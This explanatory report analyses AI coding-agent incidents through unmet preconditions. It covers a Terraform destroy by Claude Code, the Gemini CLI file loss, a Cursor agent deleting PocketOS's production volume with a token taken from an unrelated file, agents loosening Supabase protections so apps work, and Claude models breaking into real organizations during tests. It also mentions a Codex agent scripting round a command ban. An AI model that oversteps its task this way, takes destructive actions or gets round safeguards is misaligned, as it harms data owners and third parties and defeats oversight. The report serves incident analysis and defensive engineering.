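The easiest way to prevent the accident would have been to follow the agent's advice and create a separate Terraform project for the new site. That project would have started with an empty state file, which would have been correct because the site had no resources on AWS yet. The file on the old computer would not have mattered, and a mistaken destroy command would have removed only a half-built website. Grigorev has since separated the two projects.

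Grigorev describes moving the state file to remote storage as his most important change. It would have stopped this sequence of events early, because Terraform on the new computer would have read the right record and created no duplicates. But it doesn't make destroy safer. He had kept his development and production databases in the same state file, so a plain destroy meant for the test system would have deleted both, wherever the file was stored. Remote storage can also lock the file so that two people can't run Terraform at once, but Grigorev works alone, and a single run did the damage.

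Reading the plan would have given him a good chance of catching the error. The first plan had alerted him, but apply was already running by then. A plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database. However, the duplicates came from the same configuration as the production resources, so they had the same Terraform names and different IDs. Someone expecting a list of duplicates could have skimmed those names and approved them. The length of the list would probably have been a better clue, since the agent had already deleted some of the duplicates by other means.

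A dry run also has the precondition that nothing relevant changes before the real run. Suppose Grigorev had approved a destroy plan a minute before the agent unpacked the archive. He would have approved removing the duplicates, but a fresh destroy run without a second review would have removed the platform. Terraform can save a plan to a file together with a copy of the state at that time, but HashiCorp notes that destroy does not accept such a file. Anyone who wants to carry out exactly the deletion they reviewed has to use apply.

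Deletion protection would very likely have saved the database. Grigorev has since turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, and each should now block deletion of the database until someone removes the protection. Both settings are runtime checks that work even when the state file is wrong. With its setting on, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete the database, so a plain destroy would have failed before deleting anything, and the platform would have stayed online. AWS's setting alone would have saved the data, but it protects only the database, so Terraform could still have deleted the servers, which Grigorev could rebuild.

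An agent with enough access can remove the protection, and Grigorev doubts that blocking single commands will stop a capable agent. He told Rootly about a post in which OpenAI's agent Codex, barred from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script to do the same thing. That story is secondhand, but in this incident Claude Code had just responded to an obstacle by choosing a more sweeping command. Still, an error naming the production database, soon after an instruction not to touch production, would have given both the agent and Grigorev a clear reason to stop.

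Separate backups would have limited the loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion. With a 2 AM copy stored outside both the database and Terraform, a deletion at 11 PM would destroy at most 21 hours of submissions. Grigorev now keeps such backups and tests the nightly ones. At about 3 AM, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup, counts the rows in one table to check that it works, then stops the database and keeps it until the next day's copy is ready. The test matters because he had never fully tried restoring a backup before he needed one. All of this remains in one AWS account, so an agent with broad enough permissions could still delete the backups too.

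Grigorev also took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands or write files. The agent can still propose a plan, which he reviews before typing the commands himself. The ban on writing files would have stopped the accident, because the agent could not have replaced the state file. The ban on running commands might have helped less, because Grigorev found the destroy command reasonable when he saw it. If somebody had already swapped the files without his knowledge, he might well have run it himself. He says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder by hand, which is plausible for someone who teaches Terraform.

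This safeguard slows work down. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code lets users require permission before particular actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it make more decisions on its own, partly because that is faster. Grigorev still uses agents because of their speed. He would put development and production in separate AWS accounts for a larger team, so that an agent working on development could not reach production, but he decided that this was too much extra work for one person running his course platform.

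### The Gemini CLI file loss

A smaller incident in July 2025 also seemed to involve a command whose precondition was false, but the published explanation is doubtful. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to move the files in his working folder to another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued a command to create that folder and then another to move everything into it. Afterwards Gupta could not find the files in either folder.

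AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarizes his explanation that the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and the move then overwrote all but one of the files. On this account, the move command had the precondition that the destination folder exists. If it doesn't, Windows treats the folder's name as the file's new name. With three files, a.txt would become "anuraag_xyz project", b.txt would take the same name and replace a.txt, and c.txt would then replace b.txt, leaving only the last file.

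Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for this behavior. He also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped with the analysis. That passage is quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage.

The documentation does not support his account. On Windows, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the agent ran its commands through cmd.exe, the traditional command prompt. Microsoft's page on that prompt's move command does not mention what happens when the destination folder is missing, but it does state that move asks before overwriting a file, unless the user has turned off the confirmation or the command runs inside a batch script. The command's built-in help, reproduced on CodeProject, allows a new file name only when the user is moving a single file. So move can rename one file, but neither text supports the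 idea that it renames many files in turn.

PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, comes closer to Gupta's description. An example in Microsoft's *Move-Item* covers this mistake. The first file takes the name of the missing folder, and the command then displays an error because a file with that name already exists. Even in PowerShell, the later files do not overwrite the first.

Readers on Hacker News disagreed about how cmd.exe handles a move to a missing folder. One reported that it stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", while another was sure that it creates the folder. The strongest objection came from a third reader, who pointed out that repeated overwriting would have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but the output Gupta published showed no such file. His explanation is therefore wrong or incomplete as stated, and nobody has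 established where the files went. The agent's statement that the folder command had "likely failed silently" is weak evidence, since a model asked about its mistakes can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Whatever happened to Gupta's files, a missing destination folder is easy to guard against. One reader showed that the Linux equivalent, mv, will not move several files to a folder that does not exist, although it will rename a single file without an error. Another found that on Windows, a backslash at the end of the destination makes move treat it as a folder. If that folder does not exist, move reports that it cannot find the path and leaves the file where it was.

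## The PocketOS deletion: one operation, two sets of safeguards

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The database ran on Railway, which hosts other companies' applications. Customers who deleted stored data in Railway's web dashboard had two days to undo the deletion, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted data immediately.

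### What the agent did

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it deleted a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

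To do that, it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The agent used it to send Railway a single volumeDelete request with the ID of the volume that held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

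Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

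Crane announced on Sunday that he had his data back, according to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The article also quoted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up any backups, according to the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. So PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for data that Railway already had.

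### Four assumptions

The deletion did so much damage because of four things that a reasonable user might have believed about Railway.

| Assumption | What was true in April 2026 | Where a user could have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| A token made for managing domains can only manage domains | The token could do anything its owner could do | Railway's documentation of token types; Crane saw no warning when he created the token |
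| The volume belongs to staging | It held production data | A separate query to the API; the deletion request contained only an ID |
| Backups outlive the volume | They vanished from the customer's view with it | A list of caveats at the end of the page on backups |
| Deletion can be undone | Only if the user deleted through the dashboard | One line on the API's page about volumes |

Crane complained that every token was "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. This was partly wrong, because Railway already had tokens restricted to one workspace, or to one environment of one project. Abdelwahab said that PocketOS's token had the widest access available, but conceded that the token creation page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required. Crane was right that tokens could not be limited by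 operation. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* still lists no token type that customers can limit to, say, domains. A token restricted to the production environment would presumably still have let its holder delete production's volume.

The agent's reason for taking the volume for a staging one is less clear. When Crane asked, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. As with Gemini CLI, the agent's explanation is weak evidence, but the API's design makes it plausible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The deletion operation takes the volume's ID. Months later, a user named meirelon inspected the API and, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reported finding no operation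 for deleting a single instance. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, deleting "the staging volume" would have removed both instances. Neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed that they did. Either way, the agent could have used the same token to query the API for an instance's details before deleting anything.

Railway had documented the condition on backups near the bottom of *Backups*, which says "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quoted the line after the incident. At least one customer had noticed the problem earlier. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny wrote that they often wiped test volumes and dreaded wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. Another user answered that protecting the backups seemed impossible. Railway has since published a guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, which states that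 these backups do not protect against deleting the volume. Grigorev's AWS snapshots had the same limit.

### Two ways to delete a volume

When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway queued it for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring it, but a program's call to volumeDelete deleted the volume immediately. Cooper described the API call as a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. Users had some reason to expect both methods to work the same way, since Railway introduces its public API as the same one that powers the dashboard.

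Another customer had already lost a database because of this difference. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost*. Two volumes were attached to the same location in one database service, and the database would not start. The user tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one of them through volumeDelete, but chose the one with the production data. Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved.

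A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and quoted the warning in the API documentation. The employee added that the 48-hour window described in the volumes documentation applied only to the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". So Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. The reply didn't mention disaster backups, and the forum software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it since.

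The delay protected people only in the layer that had it, like the interlocks missing from the Therac-25. The API's warning was where a programmer might read it, but a warning that deletion is permanent does little for a caller who has the wrong volume. The forum user meant to delete a volume permanently, and so did the agent, if its explanation is accurate. Both were wrong about what the volume contained. An undo period helps with this kind of mistake because the caller doesn't need to have doubts beforehand.

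### Who was responsible

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's design exposed every customer who kept production data there. Besides objecting to its tokens and backups, he criticized its API for deleting a production volume without requiring confirmation. He also pointed out that Railway had been promoting an MCP server for agents the day before the deletion. He faulted Cursor because the guardrails it advertised against destructive commands had not worked. He listed earlier failures, including one in December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that tokens and APIs must enforce the restrictions.

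Abdelwahab answered that the API had always run whatever operation an authenticated caller requested. Deployment scripts depend on that. This is a fair account of the contract, but it leaves out an unstated precondition, that a person had already decided on the deletion. Scripts normally met this precondition because their authors chose what they would delete before they ran, whereas an agent chooses while it is running. Abdelwahab made a similar point, writing that people running a command know why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation that can drift. Cooper put it more bluntly, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions.

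Software engineers who discussed the post on Hacker News were mostly unsympathetic to the demand for a confirmation prompt. One asked where in an API anybody would type "DELETE". Another thought the agent would have answered yes, or made a second call if the deletion required two, so the agent needed narrower permissions. A third had built APIs in which a dangerous request first produces a dry run, returning a list of what would change and a random code. Sending the code back carries out only the listed changes. If the resources have changed in the meantime, the caller has to start again, which addresses the main weakness of the dry runs in the Terraform incident.

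An agent could return such a code without reading the list, but the list would have shown that this volume was in production, which the original request did not. An agent that believed it was deleting test data would then have had a reason to stop. Crane proposed a stricter check, requiring an approval that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message or email. A commenter who appears to be Crane wrote that all destructive actions should need a human. Another replied that destructive API operations would then have no purpose, since nobody could automate them. That objection is reasonable for test environments, which scripts may create and delete many times a day, but much less so for a production database, which a company seldom deletes on purpose.

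Many of the same commenters blamed Crane. He had let an agent work where it could read a powerful token, had not learned how his host stored backups, and admitted no mistake of his own in a long post. The commenters were right about the backups, because a recent copy with another provider would have spared his customers most of the trouble. But their criticism about the token was too harsh, since Railway itself found fault with how it issued tokens.

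The agent's conduct was worse than any of this, although Crane overstated it when he wrote that the agent had admitted to violating every safety rule it was given. One rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which it plainly broke, but a model may have no reliable way to tell which of its beliefs are guesses. Neither rule should have been necessary, because a task in staging gives no authority to take a token from an unrelated file and delete something with it.

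When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) covered the recovery, the reporter could find no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so their side of the argument is missing. On the available evidence, the agent made the decisive error. Cursor could have stopped the command, Railway could have made it reversible, and Crane could have greatly reduced the damage.

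### Railway's changes

Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. *Changelog #0288* (2026), which announced the change, opens by saying that one command should not be enough to wipe a production database. If the delay had been in place on April 24, the agent could still have taken the database offline. But Crane noticed in time to contact Cooper within ten minutes, so Crane could have restored the volume himself that afternoon. The delay also does not depend on the agent's cooperation. In August, when a customer asked for an earlier removal, Railway's support bot answered that nobody could shorten the window.

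Somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, that window closes on Sunday afternoon, before many companies are back at work. The window also may not cover every way of losing data. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. The answer distinguished deleting a volume, which starts the 48 hours, from wiping its contents, which apparently does not.

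The delay also created a small new problem of the same kind as the old one. After the change, volumeDelete still returned "true" and Railway's command-line program still reported the volume as deleted, but the volume stayed in the list for two more days. meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and tried again in several ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and then deleting that service. alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, described doing the same in a project that also contained a live production database. The operation's postcondition had changed from "the volume is gone" to "the volume will be gone in 48 hours", but the message had not been updated. In August, the API page still described the deletion as permanent. An agent that misread the result in the same way might well try something more drastic, as Claude Code did when its piecemeal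 deletions ran into trouble in the Terraform incident. meirelon suggested a reply along the lines of "queued for deletion, retained for 48h", which would take almost no work to add.

Railway also added a delay before backups are deleted, though they are still deleted if nobody acts. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had removed the backups' entries along with the volume's, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. With the new delay, Crane would probably have seen his backups on Friday without waiting for Railway's staff.

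On tokens, Railway promised only to reconsider how it presents the choices. Better labels might have led Crane to pick a narrower token, but Railway did not offer the one he thought he had, which could only manage domains. With that token, the API would have rejected the deletion request whatever the agent believed about the volume. Of the measures raised after the incident, a domain-only token best addresses the first thing that went wrong, but Railway's customers still could not create one in December.

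The rest of Railway's advice has less bearing on what happened. Abdelwahab recommended the company's MCP server, where tokens are short-lived, the user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab said this made it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. PocketOS's agent also bypassed the intended routes and used a token it found on disk, so the MCP server would have helped only if no such token had been there. Cooper advertised a feature called Guardrails as topical, but its two policies at the time restricted the creation of public web addresses and public network connections, not deletion.

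### What incident records can show

Much of what the public knows about this incident comes from one post that the victim wrote before the incident was over. The AI-written summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the automated AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, that PocketOS had lost some data permanently, although Crane and Railway had both announced the opposite. In August, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) described what is almost certainly the same deletion and still called the backups unrecoverable.

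The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is better because it gives the right date and mentions the recovery. But one of the three reports filed under it, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), repeats Crane's account nearly point by point, so it adds little corroboration. It also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", though April 25 was a Saturday.

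Railway's post is more useful as a check because the company had reasons to dispute Crane's version but still confirmed the request, the overly powerful token and the immediate deletion. The staging task, the credential mismatch and the agent's instructions rest mainly on Crane's word. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which assesses how well the evidence would support an insurance claim, therefore calls the incident "reported" and lists records that would strengthen the case, including the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the state of the backups. Crane published the final command and the agent's explanation, but not the full session. Such gaps are common. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain what somebody reported or submitted, while developers and the companies using the agents have the detailed logs.

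Some incidents are also far more likely to become public than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters, in which somebody has to recognize a harm as an AI failure and then report it or have someone else report it. Sudden, dramatic harm to an outspoken English-speaking victim is most likely to get through. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who lost a database through the same API call on April 13 got one reply from an employee.

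A count of such cases, like the one in Cyera's study, reveals little about risk. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases in which agents caused damage in companies, 188 of which involved no attacker. Their three categories of damage add up to 218 cases, and they do not explain why this matches neither total. The largest single group, with 65 cases, is deleted data and destroyed code.

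Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times agents did comparable work, which nobody has counted. The 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million such runs, or one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. The failure count is also incomplete, since Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies keep many incidents quiet. Of the 7,246 records collected, 188 (2.6%) met the study's criteria, but that percentage is not a failure rate. The study also found a steep rise in reports from December 2025, which could be because agents became more dangerous, more people used them, or more people posted about them.

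*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), another collection of public cases, states that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. Such collections can show that a sequence of events is possible and give engineers a specific case to test a safeguard against, as with Railway's changes. They are a poor record of safeguards that work, because people seldom report those cases. For example, if the 48-hour delay lets a customer save a database by clicking a link in an email, the incident will probably never be added to a collection of AI failures.

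## Supabase: a public database key that is safe only with access rules on

On January 31, 2026, security researchers read private data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using a key that the site gave to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key was meant to be public, but the database lacked the access rules that make such a key safe. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. In the Terraform and PocketOS incidents, an agent's command caused immediate damage, and the owner soon noticed. An agent that writes software can also leave a condition unmet in the finished product, and this omission may harm the product's users much later.

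### How a public key can be safe

In a traditional web app, the browser sends requests to a server program, which decides what the user may see and fetches it from the database. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, lets an app do without most of that program. Code in the browser queries the tables through a web interface called the Data API. Each request includes a key that identifies the project and that anyone can copy from the page's code. Requests from a logged-in user also include a personal token.

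The database limits these requests through grants and row-level security (RLS). A grant allows a role, such as "anonymous visitor" or "logged-in user", to use a table. RLS controls which rows of the table that role can read or change. A developer turns RLS on for each table and then writes rules called policies. A typical policy is `auth.uid() = user_id`, which limits logged-in users to rows with their own ID.

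Suppose a table holds 1,000 messages, three of them Ana's. Under that policy, a request for every row returns three messages to Ana and none to a stranger. With RLS off and both roles granted access, it returns all 1,000 to either of them. With RLS on but no policies, it returns nothing to anyone. A policy that applies to everyone and whose condition is simply "true" returns all 1,000 again. So publishing an app has this precondition:

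{every exposed table has rules that match what each kind of user may see and change} publish {users can reach only the data meant for them}

Supabase's *Row Level Security* documents the most important precondition by telling developers to enable RLS on every table in an exposed schema (a named group of tables). Supabase's automatic checker treats an omission as an error, according to *RLS Disabled in Public*. But until 2026, Supabase granted both roles full access to any table created with ordinary database commands, and RLS stayed off until somebody turned it on.

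### Why the app works without the rules

An owner testing a new app logs in, writes a message and sees it appear. The browser code requests only that user's messages, so the page looks the same with or without RLS. The difference shows only when somebody sends a request that the app never sends. Hoare's division routine hangs when the divisor is 0, but an app without access rules has no symptom that its owner would notice.

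An app can appear to work with RLS off, but if an agent turns it on without writing any policies, pages come up empty and the owner asks for a fix. The agent can make the page work either by writing the right policy or by loosening the protection. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found in AI-written apps to fixes that loosened protection to get the app working. In one app, the agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.

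A useful test has to request data as an outsider would. The tester sends the public key without logging in and asks for every row, then logs in as a second user and asks for the first user's rows. This takes a few minutes, but somebody has to know that it is needed, and an agent may not learn this from its tools. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build web apps, lists 11 Supabase tools that agents could use. One changes the database's structure, and its description mentions version tracking, a name and a query, but not access rules. A separate tool reports missing RLS policies, but the agent has to think to call it.

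### The Lovable disclosure

Lovable is a Swedish company that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In March 2025, those apps usually used Supabase as their database. On March 20, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He changed one of the page's requests to fetch the whole table of users and received about 500 email addresses.

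*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked the 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. They could get the list because the showcase had the same flaw. Their script opened each app's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and altered them to request all the data. It found 303 exposed endpoints (the addresses that receive such requests) in 170 apps (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

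The script checked only homepages, so it missed anything that an app requests after login. However, three of the six endpoints that Palmer prints as examples are functions that return keys or tokens, so missing rules on tables may not explain all 303.

Palmer returned to Linkable in May and found that the site now had access rules for logged-in users. But when he removed the login token from his request, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him read everything. He could also add a record marked "paid" without paying. The table's rules still did not meet the precondition for using the public key safely.

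Lovable confirmed receipt of Palmer's first email but, by his account, never answered it. He published the flaw on May 29 as CVE-2025-48757, its number in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Lovable replied on X that it was "not yet where we want to be" on security (Albergotti, 2025, *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*). The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, lists the entry as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

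That position is hard to reconcile with Lovable's marketing. In a thread that April, the company had told users that an app built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also warned about misconfigured databases and suggested a human review for sensitive data. Many of its customers chose the service because they could not program, so they could not have done such a review themselves. Palmer's employer had a commercial interest in the story, but an engineer at Palantir independently found and publicized the same problem in April.

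### Moltbook

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found Moltbook's key within minutes of browsing the site. They used it to request a few agents' names and secret tokens, and the database returned them. The exposed tables held about 4.75 million records, including tokens for 1.5 million agents. Those tokens would have let anyone post as any of these agents. The database also exposed 4,060 private conversations, some containing passwords or keys for other companies' services.

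Wiz reports 35,000 exposed email addresses. One table held 29,631 of them, and another held records of more than 17,000 account owners, so the total can be right only if most of those owners had no address on file.

Wiz traced the exposure to a single setting, but its timeline shows that the repair took several fixes over almost three hours. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. The Moltbook team had closed three tables by 23:29 and four more, including the private messages, by 00:13. Wiz then found that a stranger could still edit any post and so plant instructions that the thousands of agents reading the posts might follow. The team blocked editing at 00:44. Wiz found three more open tables at 00:50, and the team closed the last of them at 01:00.

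When access is open by default, the people securing a database have to remember every table and operation, and anything they forget stays open. If Moltbook's tables had been closed by default, forgetting one would have broken a feature and someone would have complained.

### How often the rules are missing

Nobody appears to have measured directly how often agents leave out RLS, but several groups have looked for live apps that expose data. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports a scan of AI-built apps that use Supabase. The security company UpGuard checked Supabase sites in general, according to a summary on Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*. Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) reports a larger scan of Lovable apps.

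| Scan | What it covered | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcase apps from Lovable | 170 (10.3%) |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built apps using Supabase | 39 (3.6%) |
| UpGuard, quoted by Abbi Labs, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 16,326 databases (about 5%) |
| Scan reported by Ganglani, November 2026 | 159,041 Lovable apps | About 4,000 (2.5%) |

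The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, and UpGuard's sites include some that people wrote by hand. Symbiotic Security's count of 172 apps in which strangers could change or delete records is doubtful. The company says that its scanner attempts deletions, but also that it modifies nothing. A deletion under RLS can finish without an error while removing no rows, so a successful response is weak evidence that strangers can delete records. The count would also mean that four times as many apps allow deletion as reading, which would be strange.

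Deng and colleagues studied fewer apps more closely. They had AI auditors search for flaws in 200 live apps whose code was at least 90% AI-written, then checked the results by hand. In 128 of the apps (64%), they found at least one failure to control who could do what. They did not count missing RLS separately. They also had no comparable group of human-written apps, so the study cannot show that agents do worse than people.

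Of all the flaws, 55.5% broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned but that safe code required. To find out what would help, Deng and colleagues restored projects to their condition before a flaw appeared and gave an agent the same task again. For 22 such flaws, the agent repeated the mistake in 24% of runs with a short, ordinary prompt. A stronger model did no better. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 6%, and security instructions cut it to 9%. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that the model was often able to follow the rule but the short prompt did not lead it to do so.

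### Warnings, scans and a default that refuses access

Supabase first tried warning users by labeling unprotected tables in its dashboard and emailing their owners, according to a review of its 2025 security work (Supabase, 2026). Moltbook's exposure came to light a few weeks after that review. Its founder should have received such an email, though nobody has reported whether he did, and an owner who has never heard of RLS may not know how to respond to one. Agents also ignore warnings, including their own. In 90 of the 434 runs in which Deng and colleagues saw a flaw return, the agent recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a comment or recommendation instead of fixing it.

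Scanning works better when it runs automatically. Lovable introduced a scan in April 2025, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. In *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), Lovable conceded that the scan could miss incorrect setups and announced an AI reviewer to look for them. Since June 2026, a 10-to-15-second scan has run automatically before each app goes live, according to Lovable (2026). It now also flags rules that give everyone access.

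According to Lovable's documentation as of December 2026, users can publish despite unresolved critical findings unless an administrator has blocked this. The block is on by default only in new workspaces for large companies. Solo builders, who are less likely to understand the findings, have to turn it on themselves.

A scanner also has trouble judging whether a rule is correct. Public read access was right for Moltbook's posts but disastrous for its private messages. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes a system for finding such flaws, explains that authorization depends on who may act on what, which tracing data through a program does not reveal. An AI reviewer can often infer the app's purpose from its code. Lovable's advanced checks attempt this, but they usually run only when someone starts or schedules them.

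The problem remains if a server program makes the access decision, as the security executive Alex Stamos recommended to Albergotti. In an example from *ABSENTIA*, server code returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to the person requesting it. A narrower key, like the domain-only token that PocketOS needed, would not help because the app has to read the same tables.

The strongest remedy is to deny access by default. In 2025, Supabase began turning on RLS automatically, but only for tables made in its dashboard. Agents usually create tables with database commands, so their tables did not get this protection, just as Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover PocketOS's agent. On April 28, 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would be unreachable through the Data API until somebody granted access, however the tables were created. This became the default for new projects from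 May 30 and reached existing projects on October 30. Supabase explained that the old default dated from a time when a person reviewed each new table, so that review was itself an unstated precondition.

With the new default, forgetting to grant access causes an error during the first test. This is much better than a silent leak, but the error message creates a new risk. To help agents correct themselves, it includes the exact command that grants the missing permission. Supabase tells developers to grant access, enable RLS and write policies as one unit, but the suggested command only grants access. An agent that runs it and sees the page working may stop there, leaving the table as open as it would have been under the old default.

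Supabase also offers an optional setting that turns on RLS for every new table, however someone creates it. With both protections in place, an agent that followed the hint would still get no rows until it wrote a policy. It could write one that gives everyone access, but a reviewer or scanner could then find that policy in the code. Neither protection changes existing tables, so the databases that UpGuard found in September stay exposed until their owners act.

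## Security tests that assumed an isolated network

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Supabase's public key is safe only if the database has access rules, and an instruction to attack depends on a barrier in the same way:

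{the agent can reach only systems built for the exercise} attack whatever may lead to the goal {nobody outside the exercise suffers harm}

Anthropic had put this precondition in the prompt, but as a statement of fact that nobody had checked.

### The four incidents

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret (the "flag") hidden on a target machine. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products, because the tests measure what a model can do without them. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. The table follows Anthropic's account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

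| Model | What went wrong inside the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside system, changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag | Entered a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and copied user data; in one run, deleted an account | It lost access |
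| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered an outside system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No known fault apart from the open connection | Published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

In three of the four incidents, the model left the exercise after losing its target or failing to find the flag. So the tests also needed to give the model a way to finish or stop. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, and in every replay it quit within four turns of losing its target. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to give up eight times.

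### Who supplied the tests and who checked them

Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environments. Anthropic supplied the models and the prompt, so the statement that the network was closed came from a company that had not built the network.

Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), blamed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular and said that neither had known about the open connection until late July. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise argues that realistic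 tests sometimes need controlled access. Irregular could have considered an open connection normal while its customer assumed the connection was closed.

Neither company has said publicly which of them was responsible for isolation, though Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. There is also no sign that anyone verified the isolation before a run. Anthropic listed carefully validating every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Ariane 5's engineers had also trusted a component without testing it in its new surroundings.

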